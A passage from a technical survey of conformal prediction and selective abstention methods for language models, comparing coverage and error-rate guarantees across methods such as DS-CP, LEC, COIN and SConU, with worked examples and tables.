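For example, suppose 20 of 100 calibration questions involve numbers, but 80% of new questions will. Each numerical calibration question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each of the others 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the weights add up to 100. A new numerical question adds its own weight of 4, which is 4/104 = 3.8% of the new total, so the threshold is infinite for any α below that. Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set, (Σw)²/Σw², to about 31 questions.

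The guarantee is exact if the weights are correct and the relation between question and answer is the same in both settings. Neither condition is easy to check for language models. Estimating the weights from raw text is infeasible, according to Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. Their method, DS-CP, has four steps:

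1. Convert the calibration questions and a batch of new questions into lists of numbers with an embedding model.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and turn its probabilities into weights.
3. Replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration question, so that a single extreme question can't make the threshold infinite.
4. Compute one threshold for the whole batch.

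DS-CP needs new questions but not their answers. Its coverage is at least 1−α minus a penalty that depends on how much the scores differ between the two settings. The penalty is zero under exchangeability, but nobody can compute it for a real shift without the answers to the new questions. DS-CP therefore can't guarantee 90% coverage on a new subject.

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in MMLU. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs and 16 open models, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs with every model, and with several models it missed the target on more than half of the pairs, though not always by much. DS-CP raised the median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls rarer, but its sets were modestly larger.

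Lin and colleagues argue that DS-CP corrects for the shift rather than just enlarging every set, because coverage improved most where it had been lowest. But the ordinary method at a lower α could produce the same pattern, since pairs with nearly full coverage have little room to improve. Comparing the two methods at equal average set size would show how much the weights contribute. The experiments cover only multiple choice, and Lin and colleagues say that free text would need new scores and new ways to evaluate the sets.

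Labelled questions from the new subject allow a firmer guarantee. Group-wise (or Mondrian) conformal prediction computes a separate threshold for each predefined group. Each group has its own marginal guarantee, which still holds if the mix of groups changes. At α = 0.1, a group needs at least nine calibration questions for a finite threshold, but with so few, coverage varies widely between calibration sets. With 100 questions per group, the standard deviation of coverage is about three percentage points.

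In the Math experiment, calibrating on a few hundred labelled Math questions would have given sets with at least 72% coverage on average over all Math questions, whereas SConU answered at most a fifth of them. The sets would have been larger, perhaps containing many of the ten options, but a user could still decline the questions with the largest sets afterwards, using Jin and Ren's correction. Calibrating this way looks like the better choice for anyone who can label a few hundred questions. DS-CP is more suitable when only unlabelled questions are available, and SConU's p-value can serve as a quick warning for individual questions.

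### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each question

Vovk's impossibility result rules out making groups so small that each holds a single question, because a calibration set almost never contains the new question.

Two worlds could differ only in the correct answer to one question and its close rewordings, which together make up one in a million of all questions. A calibration set of 1,000 questions has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. Otherwise, the method has the same data in both worlds and returns the same set. To cover the question at 90% in each world, it has to include each world's answer nearly 90% of the time. Since any answer could be the correct one in the second world, the method would have to include every possible answer about that often.

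*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) restates the result that, when the answer is a number, such a method must return intervals of infinite expected length.

One could instead require 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of questions, without naming the groups. The simple way is to lower the overall miss rate to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so that even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 10%. But a 0.5% miss rate is usually unattainable when sampling fails on several percent of questions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes that earlier work also found such relaxed targets inherently difficult.

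Stronger guarantees require an assumption that links different questions. Lin and colleagues assume in one of their theorems that questions with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. This is plausible for broad topics but doubtful for single facts. "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "Who first illustrated *Frankenstein*?" are similar questions, yet a model may answer only the first correctly.

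### Miss rates by set size

Wang and colleagues say SConU approximates this kind of coverage on medical questions. Their evidence is the miss rate among sets of the same size, which the table gives before and after filtering, averaged over 100 splits. The first two rows use MedMCQA, and the last two use the clinical knowledge questions in MMLU.

| Model and score | Permitted miss rate | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
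|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, token probabilities | 34% | 34.3% → 30.6% | 28.0% → 3.5% | 10.6% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, frequency | 34% | 33.9% → 30.3% | 28.7% → 28.0% | 21.8% → 0% |
| Vicuna-7B, both combined | 30% | 32.3% → 32.3% | 38.1% → 29.7% | 21.1% → 7.3% |
| Vicuna-13B, both combined | 30% | 30.5% → 29.7% | 27.7% → 18.1% | 28.1% → 0% |

Most of the miss rates fell, but single-answer sets from Vicuna-7B still missed more often than permitted. The miss rates of zero are hard to interpret without knowing how many sets they were calculated from. Filtering by uncertainty probably removes most of the larger sets, and if only five remained, finding no misses among them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 45%.

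Even a perfect result in every column would not establish coverage for individual questions. The questions that receive single-answer sets can include some that the model always gets right and others that it always gets wrong. The check is still useful because people are likely to trust a single-answer set more than a larger one.

Trusting only the small sets is itself a form of selection, so it can reduce coverage. Jin and Ren showed this with predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care. When they kept only the prediction intervals that spanned at most five days, intervals from ordinary conformal prediction missed the true length of stay more often than permitted. Calibrating on patients who would have passed the same selection brought coverage back to its target but widened the intervals.

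## Giving one answer or declining: limits on the error rate

SConU declines some questions and returns a set of answers for each of the others. Someone who needs a single answer can use selective answering. The system returns the model's answer if the answer's uncertainty score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise declines. It does this separately for each question, unlike SAFER, which rejects a whole task when the chosen risk level is unachievable. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

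### Four meanings of an error limit

A limit of 10% on errors can refer to four different quantities:

- The share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. Declined questions count as no error.
- The expected selective risk, which is the probability that an answer is wrong given that the system returned it. Both the calibration set and the question are random here.
- The selective risk of the one threshold that the user keeps. A high-probability guarantee holds this under the limit for at least a share 1−δ of calibration sets.
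- The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong answers among those selected from a batch. An empty selection counts as zero.

Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a lenient threshold, with which the model answers 80% of questions and gets 12% of those answers wrong. The other half lead to a strict threshold, with which it answers 20% of questions and gets 2% of those answers wrong. The model then answers 9.6% of all questions incorrectly with the lenient threshold and 0.4% with the strict one.

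| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | (9.6% + 0.4%)/2 = 5% |
| Expected selective risk | (9.6% + 0.4%)/(80% + 20%) = 10% |
| Selective risk of the threshold in use | 12% or 2% |
| False discovery rate in large batches | (12% + 2%)/2 = 7% |

Only the high-probability guarantee fails with a limit of 10%, but with a limit of 8% the expected selective risk is also too high. This risk exceeds the false discovery rate because it gives more weight to the lenient threshold, which returns four times as many answers.

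### Wrong answers as a share of all questions

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. A stricter threshold never increases this loss, so conformal risk control applies without changes. The method picks the most lenient threshold for which

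(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.1, this allows up to 99 wrong answers, no matter how many questions the system answers. If it answers only 300, about a third of its answers may be wrong.

The main confidence score, the match count, requires only the model's text output. The model answers once at temperature 0 and ten more times at 0.9, then judges how similar each of the ten is to the original answer. The score is the number that match. Users who can't set the temperature to 0 can return the sampled answer with the most matches, which takes more comparisons. In a variant, the expected match count, the model is prompted once for the number of matches, and the score is the average of the possible counts, weighted by their token probabilities.

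Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the scores with Gemini Pro on 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, a benchmark of questions about when a person could have visited a place. The answers are often long. The table gives the results for 3,200 calibration questions and α = 0.1. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Score | Answer rate | Answered wrongly, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
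|---|---|---|---|
| Match count | 88.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| Expected match count | 88.3% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 78.1% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

All three scores met the limit that the method controls. But with log-probabilities, 10.8% of the answers were wrong, so the same run would have failed a 10% limit on selective risk. The match count takes only eleven values, which is probably why its error rate stayed well below the limit. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probabilities did about as well as the match count.

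A very small calibration set can make the system decline many more questions. With 15 calibration questions, the rule allows no wrong answers, and the system declined 58% of questions when it used match counts. With 20, the rule allows one wrong answer, and the system declined 14%.

A language model also marked the answers in this test. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked its marking by hand on 100 answers and found four mistakes at the cut-off they chose. They calculate that the true error rate is on average at most five percentage points above the measured one. For the 6.5% in the table, the true rate could therefore be as much as 11.5%.

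The paper's results for high-probability versions of the method are hard to trust. With ten calibration questions and no errors, one of its bounds on the error rate is still 34%, so at a 10% limit the rule should decline every question. In the paper's table, however, the system answered 12.3% of all questions wrongly.

### Why selective risk is harder to control

Selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given, and a stricter threshold can reduce both. Suppose a system answers 60 questions and gets four wrong, an error rate of 6.7%. If a stricter threshold removes ten of the right answers, the error rate rises to 4/50, or 8%. Miscoverage, by contrast, can't rise as prediction sets grow. The usual proof of conformal risk control requires a monotone loss, so it doesn't apply to selective risk.

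*LEC*, short for linear expectation constraints, gets rid of the division. Let S be 1 if the system answers and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if it answers wrongly. As long as the system sometimes answers,

E[Z]/E[S] ≤ α exactly when E[Z − αS] ≤ 0.

At α = 0.1, each wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total and each right answer subtracts 0.1. LEC sorts the calibration answers from least to most uncertain and accepts the largest number k for which the total is at most −1. This is the same as requiring

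wrong answers + 1 ≤ αk.

If the system answers 400 calibration questions, at most 39 of the answers may be wrong.

The method works with any uncertainty score. The main experiments used the entropy of the option probabilities on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. On TriviaQA, they used a text-only version of semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers. The results are averages over 500 random splits, each using half of the dataset for calibration.

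OpenChat-3.5's error rate on CommonsenseQA averaged 4.97% under a 5% limit. Answer rates at that limit were 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, 33.4% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 50.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. When one model declines a question, LEC can also pass it to a second model. Passing questions from Qwen2.5-3B to LLaMA-3.1-8B gave an answer rate of 33.9%, barely more than LLaMA-3.1-8B reached alone, but the smaller model supplied about half of the answers. The two models' thresholds need to be calibrated together, because calibrating each separately at the same limit pushed the combined error rate above it.

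### Where LEC's guarantee breaks down

*LEC* states that the expected selective risk is at most α for any exchangeable data. Its proof treats the calibration questions and the new question symmetrically, but only the calibration questions determine the threshold. In conformal risk control, the guarantee holds despite this asymmetry because the loss is monotone. LEC's loss isn't monotone, so this argument doesn't apply, and picking the largest passing threshold favours thresholds that passed by luck.

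If the uncertainty score carries no information, LEC's expected selective risk can be twice the limit. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, its score is random and the limit is 10%. In about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of calibration sets, the ten answers with the lowest scores are all correct, so LEC finds a passing threshold. Since the score is random, 20% of the answers under any threshold are wrong. Calibration sets that lead to no answers don't lower this average, so the expected selective risk is 20%.

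A useless score can look good by chance on a finite calibration set. A rule that learns its threshold from such a set therefore can't limit the expected selective risk for every possible distribution unless it never answers. A valid guarantee needs either an extra assumption or a different target.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder counterexample in which a safe threshold does exist. With 25 calibration questions and a limit of 20%, LEC's expected selective risk is 20.8%, calculated exactly for an artificial distribution. In the paper's experiments on real questions, LEC's error rate never exceeded 20% by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, so the failure may matter little when calibration sets are large and scores are informative.

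### An asymptotic guarantee

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, give a guarantee that holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. They accept a threshold only if LEC's condition also holds at every stricter threshold, which rules out thresholds that pass by chance when a stricter one fails. The guarantee requires the answer rate to stay above zero in the limit.

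The proof relies on the calibration average approaching the true average at all thresholds at once. The same argument works for LEC's original rule, so the stricter condition isn't necessary for an asymptotic guarantee. The stricter condition may make behaviour more stable with finite data.

The rule also doesn't work as printed, because it declines every question at the 15% limit used in the experiments. At the strictest threshold, the system answers one calibration question, which can lower the average by at most α/n. The default correction adds (1−α)/(n+1), which is larger for any limit α below 33%, however many calibration questions there are. A user could fix this by starting the check only once the system has answered a minimum number of calibration questions.

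The reported results must come from another version of the rule. Average error rates were 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on the medical benchmark MedMCQA, with answer rates of 46.2% and 58.7%. These answer rates are about three percentage points below LEC's. On CoQA, the error rate exceeded 15% in 12.5% of splits, compared with 25.5% for LEC. Without the exact rule, it is hard to know how far to rely on this improvement.

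Lin and Dong also tried the standard fix for non-monotone losses, which replaces each loss with its largest value over all stricter settings. A correct answer has a loss of −α, but a stricter setting can decline it, which has a loss of 0, so the replaced loss is 0. Correct answers then cannot offset wrong ones, and a rule that requires a negative total can never accept an answer.

### Starting from a threshold known to be safe

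Wang and colleagues' remedy starts with an anchor, a threshold that independent data have shown to be safe. The anchor's margin η is the answer rate multiplied by the gap between α and the selective risk. For example, if α = 0.2 and the model answers half of all questions at the anchor and gets 4% of those answers wrong, the margin is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.04) = 0.08.

The final calibration may raise the threshold past at most h further calibration scores. A new question lands in this extra region with probability at most h/(n+1), and an error there costs 1−α. Apart from a tiny correction, the margin covers the worst case if

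(1−α)h ≤ (n+1)η.

With 1,000 calibration questions, this allows h = 100, so the answer rate can rise from 50% to about 60%. Even if all the extra answers were wrong, 12% of questions would get a wrong answer, which is 20% of the answers given.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the data used to certify the anchor, the selective risk averaged over final calibration sets is at most α. It therefore needs labelled data for both certification and final calibration, which used 35% and 25% of each dataset in the experiments.

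The table shows results at a 20% limit, averaged over 100 repetitions. Each cell gives the answer rate, then the error rate among answers. The last column shows the less conservative of two versions that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark and model | LEC | Anchor alone | Anchor with expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0%, 16.0% | 67.3%, 5.4% | 77.5%, 7.8% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-8B | 94.7%, 20.0% | 54.3%, 7.1% | 60.7%, 8.8% |
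| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8%, 20.2% | 37.2%, 9.9% | 39.0%, 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7%, 19.9% | 0.4%, 12.2% | 0.4%, 12.2% |

The loss in answer rate is largest on TriviaQA, where the margins are small. Part of this loss comes from choosing the anchor with the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues instead chose the loosest threshold that passed certification, the answer rate for Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA rose to nearly 100%, with a 16.0% error rate.

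They also ran Learn Then Test, which answered more questions than the expanded anchor in 51 of 60 comparisons. Learn Then Test gives a high-probability guarantee for the threshold actually in use, which is usually what a user wants. The stability-based method therefore seems more useful for repairing LEC's theory than in practice.

### High-probability limits with COIN

*COIN* (2025) limits the selective risk with high probability. It computes an upper confidence bound on this risk from the calibration set and picks the largest threshold whose bound is within the limit. It works with uncertainty scores from token probabilities or from text alone.

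Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out this type of rule in full:

1. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration answers.
2. For each threshold, count the calibration questions that the system would answer and the wrong answers among them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate, using δ/K in place of δ.
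4. Keep the largest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, decline every question.

For a fixed threshold and a given number of answers, the number of wrong answers follows a binomial distribution, so the bound is valid. Dividing δ by K is the Bonferroni correction. Dong and Shinnou's pseudocode leaves out this division and tries every calibration score as a threshold, so it doesn't match their proof.

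Suppose the system answers 400 calibration questions, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A threshold fixed in advance passes with up to 29 wrong answers. Testing 20 candidate thresholds lowers that limit to 23, or to 5 if Hoeffding's inequality replaces Clopper–Pearson. LEC would allow 39. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't divide δ by the number of candidates, so it could still allow 29, provided that all stricter candidates also pass.

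This guarantee holds even for the random score from the earlier example. The rule may pick a bad threshold by luck, but it does so for at most 5% of calibration sets, which the guarantee allows.

*LEC* includes a comparison with this kind of bound on TriviaQA. The table gives the share of correct answers each rule kept. A dash means no threshold passed for that rule.

| Model | Limit | LEC | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
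|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5% | 27.1% | 23.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 71.9% | 62.4% | – |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 5% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 53.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | – | – | – |

For Qwen2.5-3B at the 10% limit, the error rate among answers averaged 9.9% with LEC and 8.8% with Clopper–Pearson. With the Clopper–Pearson confidence bound, the user loses between three and ten percentage points of correct answers in these rows but gets a valid guarantee about their own threshold.

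### Selecting from a batch with Conformal Alignment

Some users have a batch of outputs and want to know which ones they can use without checking. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) selects such outputs while controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of selected outputs that are not acceptable. In its radiology example, human experts can review the reports that the method doesn't select.

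The method first trains a small model on labelled examples to predict how likely an output is to be acceptable. This predictor can use whatever information the provider returns, including text-only measures of uncertainty. A separate calibration set of n questions then turns each new prediction into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers with a prediction at least as high)/(n + 1).

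With 999 calibration questions, an answer has p = 0.05 if 49 wrong calibration answers have predictions at least as high as its own. A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers have predictions this high.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the m p-values in the batch, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most αk/m, and selects the k answers with the smallest p-values. In a batch of 100 with α = 0.1, it selects an answer with p = 0.05 if at least 50 answers have p-values of 0.05 or less. The chance that an answer is wrong and has a p-value that low is at most 5%, so the batch contains at most five such answers on average, or 10% of a selection of 50.

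The same answer can pass in an easy batch and fail in a hard one. With a batch of one question, the method answers when p ≤ α, which is the rule Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use. The false discovery rate is then the probability of answering wrongly, and refusals don't count as errors. Counting empty selections as zero also makes a guarantee possible without extra assumptions. With the random score, most batches would yield no selection, and these zeros would keep the average low even though 20% of the selected answers are wrong.

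*COIN* reports keeping significantly more acceptable answers than Conformal Alignment on its question-answering datasets. But the two methods control different quantities, so the comparison doesn't show which one a user should choose.

### The minimum share of questions to decline

However good the calibration is, a system that makes many errors has to decline some questions to meet a strict limit. Kotte calculates the minimum. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, M the largest possible loss on one question, and p the answer rate. The answered questions contribute at most αp to the average loss, and the declined ones would have contributed at most M(1−p). So

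μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), which gives 1−p ≥ (μ−α)/(M−α).

The bound assumes that α is below both μ and M, that the model's answers stay fixed, and that the true selective risk is at most α. No calibration method could lower the bound, even with perfect knowledge of the data distribution.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, M is 1. If a model gets 24% of questions wrong and the limit is 10% of the answers given, the system has to decline at least 0.14/0.9 = 15.6% of questions. This minimum assumes that the model would have got every declined question wrong, which leaves 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4 for every 100 questions. If the limit were 10% of all questions, the minimum would be 14%.

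Partial credit raises the minimum refusal rate because each refusal removes less error. If no answer can lose more than half a point, the same μ and α give a minimum of 0.14/0.4 = 35%.

The table gives the minimum at a 10% limit for five of Kotte's datasets, with losses averaged over five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Average loss if answering everything | Minimum share declined |
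|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-domain) | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| MMLU science subjects | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| CoNLL-2003 (finding names in text) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Extracting data as JSON | 3.3% | 0% |

A system declines the minimum share of questions only if its uncertainty score ranks wrong answers as the most uncertain, and real scores fall far short of this. In the *LEC* experiments on CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-3B got about 24% of questions wrong. With a 5% error limit, the system needed to decline at least 20% of questions, but it declined 80%. The model would have answered most of the declined questions correctly.

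Finite calibration data add to the difficulty. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error-rate limit (5% to 20%). Kotte could certify a threshold in 51 of them using Hoeffding's inequality, and in 80 using the best of three bounds.

### Confident errors that entropy misses

One reason scores rank answers poorly is that a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's samples nearly all agreed (semantic entropy near zero) on a substantial share of TriviaQA questions, including many that the model answered wrongly.

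When all the samples for a question agree, the entropy is zero, so an entropy threshold cannot separate right from wrong answers among these questions. Suppose 40% of questions have unanimous samples and 12% of the unanimous answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that still allows any answers then gives a selective risk of 12%, so a 10% limit may be impossible to meet. A sound calibration method would usually decline every question in this case.

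Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. The table gives each score's AUROC on TriviaQA (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
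| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The two scores are only moderately correlated, and combining them generally worked better than using either alone. For example, with Ministral 8B on the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, scores based on entropy couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without declining nearly every question, and adding the probe made lower error rates possible. The main exception was a harder medical benchmark, where adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help the system meet its target error rate.

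Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The probe also needs labelled training questions and access to activations, which providers of proprietary models don't normally offer. Users who receive only text still have difficulty catching mistakes that a model makes repeatedly and confidently.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* also uses internal activations. Its score measures how strongly the layers thought to store factual knowledge change the model's internal representation, and whether the changed representation resembles those seen with correct answers. With Gemma-3-4B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the geometric score had an AUROC of 0.86, while semantic entropy had 0.44, which is worse than guessing. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K,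 the geometric score had 0.71 and semantic entropy 0.55. The geometric score had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers, which semantic entropy doesn't use.

This method fixes the answer rate instead of the error rate. To answer 60% of questions, it sets the threshold at the 60th percentile of the calibration scores, with the usual n+1 adjustment. This step needs no labels. The method then uses the labels to calculate a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of its answers were correct.

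The lower bound isn't guaranteed to hold, because its derivation treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 200 calibration questions and 60% accuracy, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A Clopper–Pearson bound on fresh answers would account for this uncertainty.

### Separate thresholds for groups

The error rate can also be high for some groups of questions even when the average is low. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately after calibration, a single threshold failed to keep errors within the limit in up to 47% of trials.

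Their method arranges the groups in a tree, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels within subjects. Each group gets its own threshold from a Clopper–Pearson bound, with δ divided by the number of groups. They call this conformal risk control, but the guarantee holds with high probability. For a new question, the system first applies the threshold of the most specific group and moves up the tree if it would decline the question at that threshold.

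A broad group's threshold therefore applies only to questions declined at the subgroup level, which tend to be harder. Salem and colleagues calibrate the threshold on those questions, because calibrating it on the whole group would make it too lenient.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method never exceeded the error limit in 500 trials with Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. Its answer rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, the method either declined every question or, with Llama-3.1-8B, slightly exceeded the limit in its worst group.

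Small groups are the main practical obstacle. With five groups, δ = 0.05 and a 10% error limit, a group needs at least 44 answered calibration questions to have a threshold, even if none of the answers are wrong. The version with a full guarantee also needs separate calibration data for each level of the tree. Salem and colleagues use the same data for all levels by default, which keeps the answer rate higher but weakens the guarantee.

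## One calibration set put through every method

This invented example applies every method to the same data to make them easier to compare. A user has 99 calibration questions, samples ten answers to each and groups the answers by meaning. At least one answer is correct for 84 questions, and none is correct for the other 15. The user wants 90% coverage, so α = 0.10. To keep the counting simple, all correct answers to a question fall into one group, and no scores tie at a threshold.

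### What each method returns

LofreeCP gives the 15 failed questions an infinite score. The threshold is the score at rank ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, but only 84 scores are finite, so it is infinite. Each prediction set therefore contains all the sampled answers to its question, and the sets cover 84 of the 99 questions, or 85%. The threshold is finite only if α is at least (15 + 1)/100 = 16%.

ConU drops the 15 failed questions and uses the score at rank ⌈85 × 0.9⌉ = 77 among the remaining 84 as its threshold. This threshold is finite, and the sets contain a correct answer for 77 of those 84 questions (91.7%), or 77.8% of all 99. ConU's sets cover fewer questions than LofreeCP's unfiltered ones, although ConU is the method whose reported coverage meets its 90% target.

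*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the failed questions and splits the error into the chance that sampling fails, which is at most (15 + 1)/100 = 16% on average, and the chance that the filter removes every correct answer. It scores the reference answer to each calibration question as one minus its group's share of the samples, so a reference that never appeared scores 1. The 90th smallest score is therefore 1, and the filter removes nothing. The sets are the same as LofreeCP's, with a stated limit on misses of 16% + 10% = 26%. That limit is loose because the 10% allows for misses from the filter, which removes nothing here.

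Suppose the user runs CPQ with ten samples per question instead of its adaptive sampling. The "everything else" label scores 2 minus the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. Suppose the 15 failed questions had 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 such answers. Sampled answers never score above 1, so the 90th smallest score overall is the sixth smallest label score among the failed questions, 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Every question with at least four answers that appeared once gets the label. Six of the failed questions qualify, so the sets cover 84 + 6 = 90 of the 99 questions.

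Some successful questions also get the label. If 12 do, 18 sets carry the label and 81 do not. Nine of those 81 sets (11.1%) lack a correct answer.

Sampling fails on 15 of the 99 questions, so SAFER's 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.22. This is well above the 0.10 limit, so SAFER returns no sets. Conformal Language Modeling also returns none, because with ten samples per question, every configuration misses at least 15 questions.

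More samples or a stronger model could help all of these methods by reducing failures. At α = 0.10, LofreeCP produces a finite threshold only if at most nine of the 99 questions are failures. SAFER, which gives a high-probability guarantee, accepts the task only if there are at most four.

### What SConU would decline

With τ = 0.10, SConU declines a new question if at most nine calibration questions are at least as uncertain, since (1 + 9)/100 = 0.10. If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, SConU declines about a tenth of them, the most uncertain ones.

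SConU can't then promise 90% coverage on the questions it answers. Wang and colleagues have the user first check the lowest reachable α, which their formula puts at 0.15. At α = τ = 0.16, the threshold is finite and SConU declines about 16% of questions. If 16% of all questions are misses and SConU declines none of them, the miss rate on the questions it answers is 0.16/0.84, or about 19%.

Filtering the calibration questions in the same way gives a proper guarantee for the answered questions. With τ = 0.10, the user drops the ten most uncertain calibration questions, and the threshold is the score at rank ⌈90 × 0.9⌉ = 81 among the remaining 89. This threshold is finite only if at most eight of those 89 questions failed, which requires at least seven of the 15 failures to be among the ten dropped.

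In the CPQ example, only six failed questions had widely scattered answers. If the filter removes exactly those six, nine failures remain and the lowest α the user can reach is (9 + 1)/90 = 11.1%. The user could then promise 88% coverage on the questions that SConU answers, but not 90%.

### One answer or none

Now suppose the user wants one answer per question and has fixed an uncertainty threshold before looking at these data. Sixty calibration questions pass the threshold, and three of their answers are wrong. These could be the three failed questions above in which every answer appeared at least twice, since repeated mistakes make a model look confident.

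Three of the 60 answers are wrong, which is 5% of the answers and 3% of all 99 questions. The rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues limits the share of all questions that are answered wrongly. It computes (3 + 1)/100 = 4%, well below the 10% limit. LEC's condition also holds, because 3 + 1 is below 0.1 × 60 = 6. But the 95% upper bound on the error rate among answered questions is about 12%, so a 10% limit cannot be certified with 95% confidence.

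With 60 answers, certification at 10% allows only one wrong answer. The same 5% error rate would pass with 120 answers, because six wrong answers would give a bound of about 9.6%. More calibration questions would therefore help here, but they would not make the model more likely to sample a correct answer in the set-based examples.

A system can also decline some questions and return sets for the others. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates both a rule for when to answer and a set of sampled responses. In the example, the user could calibrate the sets on the 60 questions that passed, with the threshold at rank ⌈61 × 0.9⌉ = 55. At least 57 of those questions have a correct sample, so the threshold is finite and the sets can reach 90% coverage on answered questions. But the single answers were already right for 57 of the 60, so sets would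 add little.

### The methods side by side

The table covers new questions, after calibration. Call counts come from the published experiments where a method doesn't fix them.

| Method | Access needed | Assumption about sampling | Guarantee | Model calls per question | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Language Modeling | Text; token probabilities for its best scores | None | High-probability coverage of 1−α | Varies, up to a cap of 20 | More samples; no sets for any question if α is too low |
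| SCOPE-Gen | Depends on the scores chosen | None | Marginal coverage of 1−α | Varies, up to a cap of 20 | More samples; calibration rejected if α is too low |
| Generative Prediction Sets | Text, plus a trained predictor | None | Marginal coverage of 1−α, counting declined questions as covered | Predicted from the question, up to a cap of 25 | Declined one by one |
| TRON | Text | Every calibration question gets a correct sample | Marginal miss rate of at most α + β − αβ | One number for all questions | No special treatment |
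| SAFER | Token probabilities by default; text with a frequency score | None | High-probability for sampling; the claim for the final sets is unproved | One number for all questions | Whole task refused if α is too low |
| LofreeCP | Text | None | Marginal coverage of 1−α with weights fixed in advance, if the threshold is finite | 20 to 30 | Smaller or empty sets; all samples kept if α is too low |
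| ConU | Text | Every question gets a correct sample | Marginal coverage of 1−α on such questions only | 10 | Often an empty set |
| MiRD | Text | None | Marginal miss rate of at most α plus the bound on failed sampling | 5 to 20 | All samples kept if α is too low |
| CPQ | Text | None | Marginal coverage of 1−α, counting the label as covered | Adaptive; averages of 7 to 30 | "Everything else" label |
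| SConU | Option probabilities or text | None | Declines at most a share τ of exchangeable questions; coverage on the rest needs a matching calibration filter | 10 or 20 with a frequency score | Declined if the model is unusually uncertain |
| Conformal abstention | Text | None | Marginal; at most a share α of all questions answered wrongly | 11 | Declined |
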